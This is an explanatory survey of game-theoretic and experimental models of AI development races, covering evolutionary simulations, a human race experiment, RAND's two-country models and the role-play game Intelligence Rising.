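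Under the earlier payoffs, two developers that keep a pledge each earn 51 per round, minus a small cost of making it. If either refuses, both work unsafely and earn 77(1 − *r*). Pledging is therefore better when the risk is above about 34 per cent, the same point at which safe work becomes better for the pair. At lower risks, developers do better by refusing, and no one punishes them for it. A developer could still sign and then cheat, earning up to 152(1 − *r*) against an honest partner. Han and colleagues find that pledges backed by sanctions produce more safety inside the zone than punishment alone, while leaving most of the risk-taking below it. However, races in this model have only two developers, so a pledge between them always covers the whole race. In a race with more competitors, one that had not signed could still win by being unsafe.

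### Unequal developers

In the models so far, any developer may race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers in a network, where they race against and copy only their neighbours. Arranging them on a grid, with four or eight neighbours each, changes very little. In scale-free networks, where a few developers have very many connections and most have few, unsafe work becomes less common across most of the zone, although the zone does not disappear.

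Highly connected developers tend to be safer in a short race, and others copy them. Cimpeanu and colleagues made the best-connected developers always choose Safe. This sharply reduced unsafe work among the rest, though the effect was smaller where the risk was low and unsafe work was better for developers. In a very long race, one permanently safe developer in a population of a thousand was usually enough to make everyone safe if it had the most connections. This also happened when risk-taking would have earned more.

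These results depend on how the simulation calculates earnings. A developer with 50 connections takes part in 50 races and keeps the earnings from all of them, so it can earn far more than its neighbours and attract many imitators. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, most of the benefit disappeared. The finding applies to an industry in which being well connected makes a company much richer, and in which smaller companies copy its safety practices as well as its products.

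*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this research, notes that all these models treat development as either safe or unsafe. None of them lets a developer take some precautions and skip others within a round.

### People play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a race experiment with human players instead of simulated developers, which follow the rules that researchers give them. The researchers recruited 471 people online to play in pairs. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. The instructions described two companies competing for "technological supremacy" and did not mention AI. Each player received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more.

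In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward by 1.5. They could then see each other's choices, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and had no finishing line. After the fifth and every later round, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending, which gives an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end, even by half a step, won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who were level shared it.

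The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under a 60 per cent maximum had a 30 per cent risk. The loser faced no risk, however many times it had chosen Unsafe, and kept its earnings from the rounds. If the players tied, each faced a risk based on its own choices.

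The table gives a player's expected earnings in units of play money, using the average of nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

Always choosing Safe is better for both players only when the maximum risk is above about 13 per cent, so of the three groups, only the 10 per cent group did not face a coordination problem.

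### The predictions made in advance

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting data. This matters because researchers who search their results afterwards can nearly always find a pattern, which may be due to chance.

They predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but from the second round onwards, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. Any effect of this increase in risk was probably small, though the result does not show that people ignore risk altogether.

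The researchers also expected players' attitudes to risk to affect their choices in the race. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Players who chose riskier gambles were not significantly more or less likely to choose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group to their original plan after seeing that many players opened with Unsafe and then responded to their opponent, which their original model had not predicted. An updated model suggested that a lower risk would make a clearer difference. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more than in either of the other groups in a simple comparison.

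But the groups also differed in other ways. The researchers collected the data for the 10 per cent group later, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, and allowed for the links between players in the same pair.

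### The patterns found afterwards

After finding support for neither prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han ran exploratory analyses of how choices changed during the race. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so.

In their main regression, the coefficient for the opponent's last move is 0.64 on the log-odds scale, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.9 (the standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 2.8). The odds of choosing Unsafe were therefore nearly twice as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after an opponent's Safe move would have about a 65 per cent chance after an Unsafe one. This estimate applies to players whose own last move was Safe and whose position in the race was average.

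The estimated effect of the opponent's last move depends on the statistical model. The analysis planned in advance, designed to test attitudes to risk, also included this move and gave it a coefficient of 0.28, or an odds ratio of about 1.3. The result was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.057). Unlike the main regression, this analysis gave each pair its own baseline, because some pairs chose Unsafe more often than others throughout. This keeps a general difference between pairs from being mistaken for a response to the last move, but it may also hide part of a real response, because strangers matched at random can become alike by reacting to each other.

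The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was significant when the regression included the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.048), but not when it left that choice out (*p* = 0.113). After a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead did not reduce the odds of choosing Unsafe again. In a simpler regression that did not let the effect of a lead depend on previous choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

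People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, although this link was only marginally significant in the full model. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these patterns do not establish cause and effect, because each choice may depend on everything that happened earlier in the race. A new experiment could test the effect of the opponent's moves directly, for example by pairing people with a computer that chose Unsafe at random.

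### A model fitted to the results

To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary simulation with four strategies. One always chooses Safe, and another always chooses Unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's last move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

Always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium in this game. If one player does so, the other can win by half a step by choosing Unsafe once and Safe from then on. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, one Unsafe move in nine rounds creates a risk of only 10 per cent. The player who makes that move can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout.

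When developers in the simulation respond strongly to earnings, always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10 per cent. The most common strategy at 60 per cent is to start with Unsafe and then copy the other player, and at 90 per cent it is to start with Safe and then copy. The strategy that starts with Safe does well at 90 per cent because it loses the race to a player who always chooses Unsafe. It falls half a step behind in the first round, then keeps pace, and earns about 17 units over nine rounds without any risk, while the winner can expect only about 12.

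This version fits people's behaviour badly. It predicts almost no Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, but players chose Unsafe more than half the time. To match the results better, Fernández Domingos and Han lowered β from 2 to 0.01 and allowed more random switching. With β at 0.01, a player has only a 62 per cent chance of copying a strategy that earns 50 units more, which is close to random. If all four strategies were equally common, about half of all moves would be Unsafe, so adding noise moves the predictions towards what people did.

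The fitted model reproduces the general pattern of more Unsafe play at 10 per cent and little difference between 60 and 90 per cent. But the researchers chose its strategies after seeing the data and fitted it to the results of only three groups. It offers a possible explanation of how people played, which a new experiment would have to test.

### From a private setback to a shared disaster

The risk in the experiment is private. After a setback, the winner loses its earnings, but nobody else is harmed. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limitation, since many real safety failures also hurt other people. If a setback also harmed others, the game would change even if the probabilities stayed the same.

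Suppose that a setback to either player wiped out the earnings of both, and that the two risks were independent. Losing on purpose would then no longer protect anyone. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect 11 units each instead of 27. Two who always chose Safe would still get 59, so players would have more to gain from an agreement to choose Safe. But a player whose opponent always chose Unsafe would still expect more from always choosing Unsafe (11 units) than from always choosing Safe (2 units). The 10 per cent group would also face a coordination problem, because the payoff when both always chose Unsafe would fall from 61 to 55.

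Han and colleagues tried a milder version of this in their original model, in which an unsafe developer's disaster also destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings. In a short race, this left the limits of the zone unchanged, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. In a very long race without monitoring, when the disaster was fully shared, the conditional strategy spread only if the risk was above 50 per cent, instead of 25 per cent, because being careful no longer protected a developer from its rival's mistakes.

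Other experiments have tested how people respond to a shared disaster, although without a race. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a climate game, devised by Milinski and colleagues, in which six players each received €40. In each of ten rounds, they could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they all lost their remaining money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

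At a 90 per cent risk, paying was clearly worthwhile for the group. Players who each paid a fair share of €20 would keep €20, while if nobody paid, each could expect to keep only €4. Yet only about half the groups reached the target. Contributions rose when the risk was high, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, but most groups narrowly missed the target, losing what they had paid in and risking the rest. The climate players had no rival to beat and no prize for finishing first, so people in a race with a shared disaster might respond less to the risk than these players did.

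## What abstract race models can and cannot show

Every race model depends on payoffs that somebody chose, and a different choice can reverse the advice. With the payoffs used earlier, holding back in the stag hunt is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 2 + *p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival holds back. In chicken, holding back is worth 2 + *p* and racing is worth 4*p*. When *p* is above two thirds, a developer should therefore hold back in the stag hunt but race in chicken.

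| Chance that the rival holds back | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Race (3.5 against 2.0) | Race (2.5 against 2.0) | Hold back (2.5 against 2.0) |
| 90% | Race (4.7 against 2.8) | Hold back (3.6 against 2.9) | Race (3.6 against 2.9) |

Anyone who recommends openness or toughness is assuming a particular game. Suppose a company announces that it will delay its next model, and its rival believes it. The rival delays too in the stag hunt, speeds up in chicken because it no longer risks a collision, and races in the prisoner's dilemma as it would have anyway. A convincing threat never to slow down would make the rival give way in chicken but race in the stag hunt.

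### Which game is the AI race?

The usual argument for racing treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so the United States has to build superintelligence before China does. Roussel and colleagues quote a similar argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

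Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premise and draw the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless, the rival would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. AI would also have to improve extremely fast to give such an advantage, and its makers are most likely to lose control of it when it improves that fast. Even if they kept control, a few people would gain enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state aware of these dangers would prefer that nobody built superintelligence. The race is then a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

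In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. They seem to have swapped the other two payoffs. As printed, a state gets 2 for holding back alone and 0 for racing alone, so it does better by holding back whatever its rival does. With those two payoffs switched, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

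Another of their examples requires much more trust. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States would go ahead in this case, and would stop only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build it. Both examples are trust dilemmas, so agreeing that a race is a trust dilemma does not settle how good verification has to be.

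*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, works out where one game turns into the other. If neither side builds the AI, both get 0. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if the AI is safe and loses *D* if it causes a disaster. With a probability *r* of disaster, building alone is worth less than nothing when

*r* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster is below a threshold, and a stag hunt when it is above. The threshold is 10 per cent if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay points out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could be stable.

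The essay emphasises that the harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold, but that harm does affect how much trust an agreement needs. Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be 71 per cent sure. Fear of the rival can therefore still cause a race in a stag hunt.

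Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questions whether developers have a selfish reason to race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argues that coordination does not always mean resisting a temptation. For example, people don't need a treaty to avoid eating sand, because almost nobody would gain by eating it. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace imagines cities racing to bring wooden horses inside their gates before their enemies do. Their hurry is not evidence that the horses contain treasure rather than soldiers. Grace leaves open which they contain, but if it is soldiers, each city should leave its horse outside even if the others bring theirs in, so it would need better information rather than an agreement.

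The comparison leaves out how one city's horse could affect other cities. A developer that stays out of the race may still be harmed by a rival's disaster or success. Grace's point is strongest against people who cite the behaviour of AI companies as proof that racing is worthwhile.

Talk of a race may also help create one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) for the concern that such rhetoric undermines cooperation. In a stag hunt, constant talk of a race could do this by making each side less confident that the other will cooperate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the gap between rhetoric and reality in a 2026 chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites.

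Some researchers doubt that developing AI slowly is safer. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a paper by Sarah Kreps on how faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

### RAND's model of two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a model for RAND that produces either game, depending on the values chosen. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops artificial general intelligence and gets *A*, while the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both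 lose *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*. Its gain, written here as *g*, is therefore

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

If *g* is greater than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *g* is smaller, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The table gives one country's expected payoffs when *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so *g* is 2.

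| Outcome | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, the rival does not | 7 | 5 |
| It does not, the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| **Game** | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Both countries accelerating remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes. If one accelerates, both incur *c* anyway, so going slowly would only reduce the other's chance of winning. But a larger *c* reduces the trust that restraint requires. The payoffs imply that a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than *g*/*c*, which is 67 per cent when *c* is 3 and 10 per cent when *c* is 20.

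Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risk. If one country thought *c* was 3 and the other thought it was 1, the second would accelerate whatever happened, and the first, knowing this, would accelerate too. They therefore recommend establishing a shared understanding of the dangers, along with ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

They also let the countries choose over many rounds. Artificial general intelligence may arrive in any round and end the game. Until it does, both countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. If each has to keep to one pace throughout, baseline development is an equilibrium when

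(*g* − *c*)(1 − *q*)/*q* < *C* − *F*

Here *q* is the probability that a round passes without the breakthrough, *C* is a country's return in a round when neither accelerates, and *F* is its return when it alone accelerates. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above and a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough in each round, restraint is stable if a country earns at least 0.12 more per round from mutual restraint than from accelerating alone. With the stag hunt payoffs, restraint becomes unstable if accelerating alone earns an extra 0.12 per round. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate these returns. In the repeated race of Han and colleagues, unsafe work earns more than safe work in every round.

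Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can react to each other. Suppose both go slowly until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. Ignoring returns before the breakthrough, a country with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs expects 6 if it keeps to this arrangement. A country that cheats expects 7 if the breakthrough comes in that round, but only 5 if it comes later, because its rival will have accelerated too. Cheating therefore raises its expected payoff only if the breakthrough has more than a 50 per cent chance of coming before the rival reacts, and faster detection lowers that chance.

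The result also depends on the assumption that progress does not accumulate. A country that cheats for one round has no lead in the next, once its rival has accelerated. In Han and colleagues' race model, an early lead is permanent, so a player that copies its rival's last move reacts too late. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that repeating the game worsens competition between the United States and China.

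### Changing the assumptions

Most of these models have one winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In the discussion below the LessWrong essay, its author considers what happens if a loser's AI is dangerous too. Holding back can then become the best choice whatever the rival does, because a second project adds a second danger. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a disaster −9, and each AI can cause a disaster independently. Then neither side should build if each AI has more than a 1 in 9 chance of causing a disaster.

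In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where neither state can leave the race, both states become less careful, not more, when the loser is dangerous. The effect of a dangerous loser therefore depends partly on whether the players can stop or only slow down.

If a second project adds danger, the race can also become a game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic, partly because in their model it would require the slower country to be more likely to win. But they assume that one accelerating country creates the same danger as two, and they suggest relaxing this assumption in future work. Suppose that *c* is 1 if one country accelerates and 4 if both do. With the other figures unchanged, a country gets 7 for accelerating alone, 6 if neither accelerates, 3 if only its rival does and 2 if both do. These payoffs make the race a game of chicken, so a country that is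 sure its rival will hold back should accelerate.

The type of game depends more on whether one side's restraint reduces the danger when the other side races than on whether a disaster harms everyone or only whoever causes it. The disaster is private in the model of Han and colleagues and shared in RAND's, yet both games change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as the risk rises. In RAND's model, one side's restraint does not reduce the danger if the other races, so no disaster is bad enough to rule out a race. Restraint does reduce it in the model of Roussel and colleagues, and if the disaster is bad enough, each state pauses whatever the other does.

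All these models also treat a country as one person. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president, who faces an election every four years, may have reasons to act against the country's long-term interest. They do not model this, but the LessWrong formula can be used to illustrate how much it could matter. If a disaster is nine times as bad for the country as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 10 per cent. For a leader who values winning three times as much as the country does, it becomes one only at 25 per cent. At risks between those two figures, a treaty could suit the country but not the leader who has to keep to it. A leader might value winning more because they hope superintelligence would greatly extend their own life, a possibility raised in a comment on the essay.

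The rules may also leave out an important move. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate AI, and argue that the threat of sabotage could deter them from trying, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* replies that the threat is not credible without nuclear weapons. Root includes sabotage in a prisoner's dilemma and finds that both countries use it, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Root's later versions first add powerful new weapons and pre-emptive strikes, which make the rivalry less stable. They then add cumulative risks to both countries, which can create room for cooperation. Adding sabotage to a model therefore doesn't settle whether sabotage prevents a race or becomes part of one.

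Bargaining can change the game if the players can enforce what they agree. If the winner in the prisoner's dilemma version of RAND's model has to give 2.5 of its payoff of 10 to the loser, the gap between first and second place falls from 8 to 3, and *g* falls from 2 to 0.75. Because *g* is now smaller than *c*, the race becomes a stag hunt. The windfall clause of Bova and colleagues works in the same way, and also relies on the winner to pay. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival, so they put more weight on verification.

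Finally, the models assume that precautions slow development. Abraham and colleagues mention that hurried work could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls development. If this made the slower country more likely to win, accelerating would be a mistake whatever the rival did, and there would be no race to prevent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues keep the conflict between speed and safety but let firms spend resources on both, so extra resources can make their race safer.

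### What carries over from one model to another

The main advantage of an abstract model is that researchers can change one cause while keeping everything else the same, which no one could do with real governments. Roussel and colleagues, for example, vary how much better it is to win safely than to lose safely. For evenly matched states in their model, cutting this difference by 30 per cent roughly halves the harm from disaster at which both can agree to pause, from 1.6 times the value of winning to 0.8.

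The change goes in the same direction in other models. A smaller gap between winning and losing leads developers to act more safely in the model of Armstrong and colleagues and makes restraint easier to sustain in RAND's. Restraint also becomes easier when a burst of speed has less effect on who wins, which in RAND's model means that *x* is closer to a half. Roussel and colleagues get a similar result by adding uncertainty about who will win. These conclusions are more reliable than any that depend on a single set of rules.

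The models also all show that a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt as the danger grows. People who disagree about which game describes the AI race may therefore accept the same mathematics but disagree about how likely and how bad a disaster would be. Writing down the payoffs makes such premises visible. In RAND's model, for example, "If we don't build it, they will" is an incomplete argument for racing because it leaves out whether *g* is greater than *c*. If it is not, a country has a reason to race only when it doubts that its rival will hold back, and an agreement could remove that doubt.

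Findings about information are harder to apply outside the models. Developers who know each other's capabilities are often more reckless in the one-shot race, but knowing each other's plans can let them hold back safely in a stag hunt. An inspector in a rival's laboratory might reveal both capabilities and plans, so neither model alone can show whether inspections would help.

The models' inputs also have to come from elsewhere. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent risk of disaster on surveys, including one in which 38 to 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. At that risk, their formulas put evenly matched states in a stag hunt if a disaster is 1.6 to 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. If the risk were 5 per cent, the range would narrow to 2.9 to 5.2 times. A government that thought a disaster was twice as bad could therefore agree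 to a pause at a risk of 15 per cent, but would race at 5 per cent.

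## How the role-play game Intelligence Rising models an AI race

In Intelligence Rising, players act as the leaders of states and technology companies racing towards radically transformative AI (RTAI). RTAI is the top level of AI in the game, with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, Ross Gruetzemacher, James Fox and others have developed the game since 2017. A team that is falling behind can propose a treaty, poach the leader's researchers or blockade Taiwan, whereas a country or company in a race model can choose only among the options the theorist has written down.

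According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a session takes about four hours. Each turn represents two years, and a game often covers ten to fourteen years.

### Teams and resources

The standard game has four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two play the governments of the United States and China. The other two play an American company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for briefing players, explains what each team can use:

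| Resource | What a team can do with it |
|---|---|
| Hard power | Take military action |
| Soft power | Shape opinion, attract researchers, influence events and laws |
| Cyber power | Hack other teams or defend against them |
| Budget | Strengthen the other powers, hire researchers |
| AI talent | Research new technologies, develop products and capabilities |

AI talent began as a count of researchers. In later games, it also stands for data and computing power.

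Teams spend their talent on a technology tree, which sets out the order in which technologies become available. In the online version, the tree has two lanes. One covers language and models of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. The tree has four levels, and research at the fourth leads to two kinds of RTAI. One is artificial general intelligence as a single system that pursues goals, and the other is "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of more specialised systems.

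Teams get bonuses for completing research. On the sample cards in the slides, a general language model adds 1 to a team's talent. It also unlocks a text-writing product, which adds 1 to the budget, and an automated propaganda tool, which adds 1 to soft power.

Global stability starts at 7 out of 10, and if it falls to 0, all players lose. Every two turns, the facilitator rolls dice to decide an American presidential election, taking into account the economy, civil unrest and any foreign interference.

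### One turn

The teams begin each turn, which lasts about half an hour, by negotiating. Each team then commits to two policy actions, at least one of them public, and assigns all its AI talent. A policy action can be anything the players think of, such as a law, a bribe or a naval exercise. No team knows what the others have chosen until the facilitator resolves all the choices at once and describes the result.

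The designers limited each government to two policy actions per turn to make attention scarce. A government that uses one action on disinformation and the other on visas has none left that turn for AI safety, and it gets only four actions in a presidential term.

To decide whether an action succeeds, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 is a success. In research, each unit of talent on a project gives the team one die. If one success is enough, the chance of getting it with *n* dice is

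1 − (2/3)^*n*

This comes to 33 per cent with one die, 70 per cent with three and 87 per cent with five. A sixth die adds only 4 percentage points, so a large laboratory may do better to run several projects at once.

The facilitator has to decide what a successful dice roll means. If the American government tries to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator decides how hard that is, who can resist and what happens to the company afterwards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators differed somewhat on such questions.

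### An invented turn

The following turn is invented. It assumes that teams roll one die for each point of power they use, and that a single success is enough.

| Team | Policy actions | AI talent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ban automated propaganda (3 soft power); offer visas to AI researchers (2 budget) | 1 on safety research | The ban passes; the visas and the research fail |
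| China | Propose talks on AI safety (3 soft power); secretly hack Alphabet (4 cyber power) | 2 on safety research | All succeed |
| Alphabet | Open laboratories in Europe (3 budget); lobby against new laws (3 soft power) | 5 on the next level of language AI | The laboratories and the research succeed; the lobbying fails |
| Tencent | Fund scholarships (2 budget); support China's proposal (2 soft power) | 3 on a customer service product | The scholarships fail; the rest succeeds |

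Alphabet publishes its breakthrough, so Tencent can build on it too. The facilitator announces that the new systems can do much routine office work, that unemployment is rising and that global stability has fallen from 6 to 5. The American government has just used an action on propaganda, a problem from an earlier turn. It can respond to unemployment next turn, but an election is due then, and the unrest will count against the president. Only China and the facilitator know that China has copied Alphabet's methods.

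Another facilitator might have decided that the ban on propaganda raised stability by a point, which would have left it at 6. The players would then have begun the next turn in a more stable world, even with the same choices and dice rolls.

### How the design changed

The game grew out of a three-person role-play in July 2017, when Avin visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page worked. CSER notes that the role-play "did not end well". For the next two years, Avin and his colleagues ran the game without fixed rules. Players chose their own roles, which ranged from presidents and generals to academics and UN officials, and the facilitator decided what their actions led to.

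In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) describe the free-form version and the first structured one, after more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. They asked players in the free-form games to be realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought was only 10 per cent likely to happen. One game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with 17.1 per cent unemployment, a universal basic income and Chinese plans for a small city on Mars. Someone had reportedly built artificial general intelligence, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

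Free-form play covered many subjects, including religion, new social movements and the hardware supply chain. But the scenarios differed so much that Avin and colleagues struggled to find patterns across them. The outcomes also depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about AI.

In September 2019, a larger group met in Oxford and produced the structured version, which had four teams, a technology tree, a limited supply of talent and a maximum of two policy actions. CSER explains that fixed roles and rules made sessions more consistent and easier for people with less expertise to run. They also made competition for researchers visible, since a researcher on one project could not work on another. Because each game had the same teams and technologies, facilitators could begin to compare what players did across games.

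The drawback was that the designers now decided which actors mattered and in what order technologies would arrive. They had tried other roles in the free-form games and found that actors who neither developed advanced AI nor governed its developers had little effect on the outcome. That is a reasonable basis for leaving them out, but the facilitators had decided what those actors' moves achieved. A facilitator who thought that public protest could stop a company might have kept a team of campaigners.

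Some players proposed products or organisations that were not on the cards. Others found the number of technologies overwhelming and chose at random, or took the first option that seemed good enough. Avin and colleagues concede that the rules partly caused this difficulty, but suspect that real decision-makers could face it too if AI speeds up its own development.

The online version followed in 2020, after a second design workshop and the start of the pandemic. Its designers reduced the technology tree to two lanes and wrote down how teams could win and how everyone could lose. They added "concerns", which are harmful consequences of particular AI applications that players can try to reduce. The 2019 version had combined all such harms in a single measure of "world chaos". Separate concerns made it easier for players to see which technology had caused which problem, but the designers had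 decided in advance which problems each technology would cause.

Online games were harder to facilitate because players negotiated in many parallel video chats and private messages. In-person games resumed in 2022, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found players more engaged and more inventive in person than online. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game since 2022.

In 2023, the designers added a policy tree based on recent research into how to govern advanced AI. The tree can suggest policies when government players run out of ideas. But it also steers players towards policies that researchers have already thought of, so games that use it are less suited to finding new ones.

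Throughout these changes, AI has advanced quickly in the game. The designers made progress faster than their own median forecasts so that players would consider that it might come sooner than they expected. Fast progress also meant that they didn't have to imagine the politics of 2050 or 2100. They were later surprised by how accurate the game's pace had proved by 2024. Players have experienced only a fast race, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would do in a slow one.

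### The study of 43 games

A 2025 study in *Futures* by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. It leaves out games with the policy tree. Avin facilitated 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together.

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI. These had 20 to 60 players. Existing groups arranged the other 38, which usually had 8 to 12 players. Think tanks and other non-governmental organisations accounted for 7 of those 38, university courses for 7, student groups for 6, other training courses for 6 and AI companies for 4. Almost half of all the games took place in Britain. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

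The findings come from the three facilitators' reflections. After a game, a facilitator could fill in a form recounting the main events and ranking how strongly eleven themes had featured, among them espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. They did this for 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Each facilitator then separately listed what decision-makers should know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines and strategies had recurred, and how running the game had changed their own views. Saeri then led a session in which the three grouped their answers and agreed on a label for each group.

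This procedure records what experienced facilitators remember and agree on, but not how often each thing happened, so most findings use phrases such as "in most games" or "in quite a few games". The facilitators had also designed the game and compared notes for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers would be.

### Companies race

When companies make all their research public, they almost always end up racing each other. They poach each other's researchers and favour projects that will increase their research capacity. They spend a lot of time telling both governments how important safety is, but tend to put off safety work until radically transformative AI (RTAI) is close, or try to persuade governments to pay for it.

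The rules encourage much of this. Teams must assign all their talent every turn, so a company can move its researchers to safer work but cannot have them stop. Some projects also make later ones faster. A company with five units of talent that completes the general language model has a sixth in every later turn, and a rival that ignored the project falls behind. Publication can let several companies take the next step at once. These games often end with more than one team building RTAI in the final turn, unlike the race models with a single winner.

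The technology tree includes safety research, so players choose how to divide their talent between speed and safety. The companies' habit of putting off safety research is therefore better evidence about players than the race itself is. It resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who takes fewer precautions to avoid losing. The game adds the possibility that someone else will pay for the precautions.

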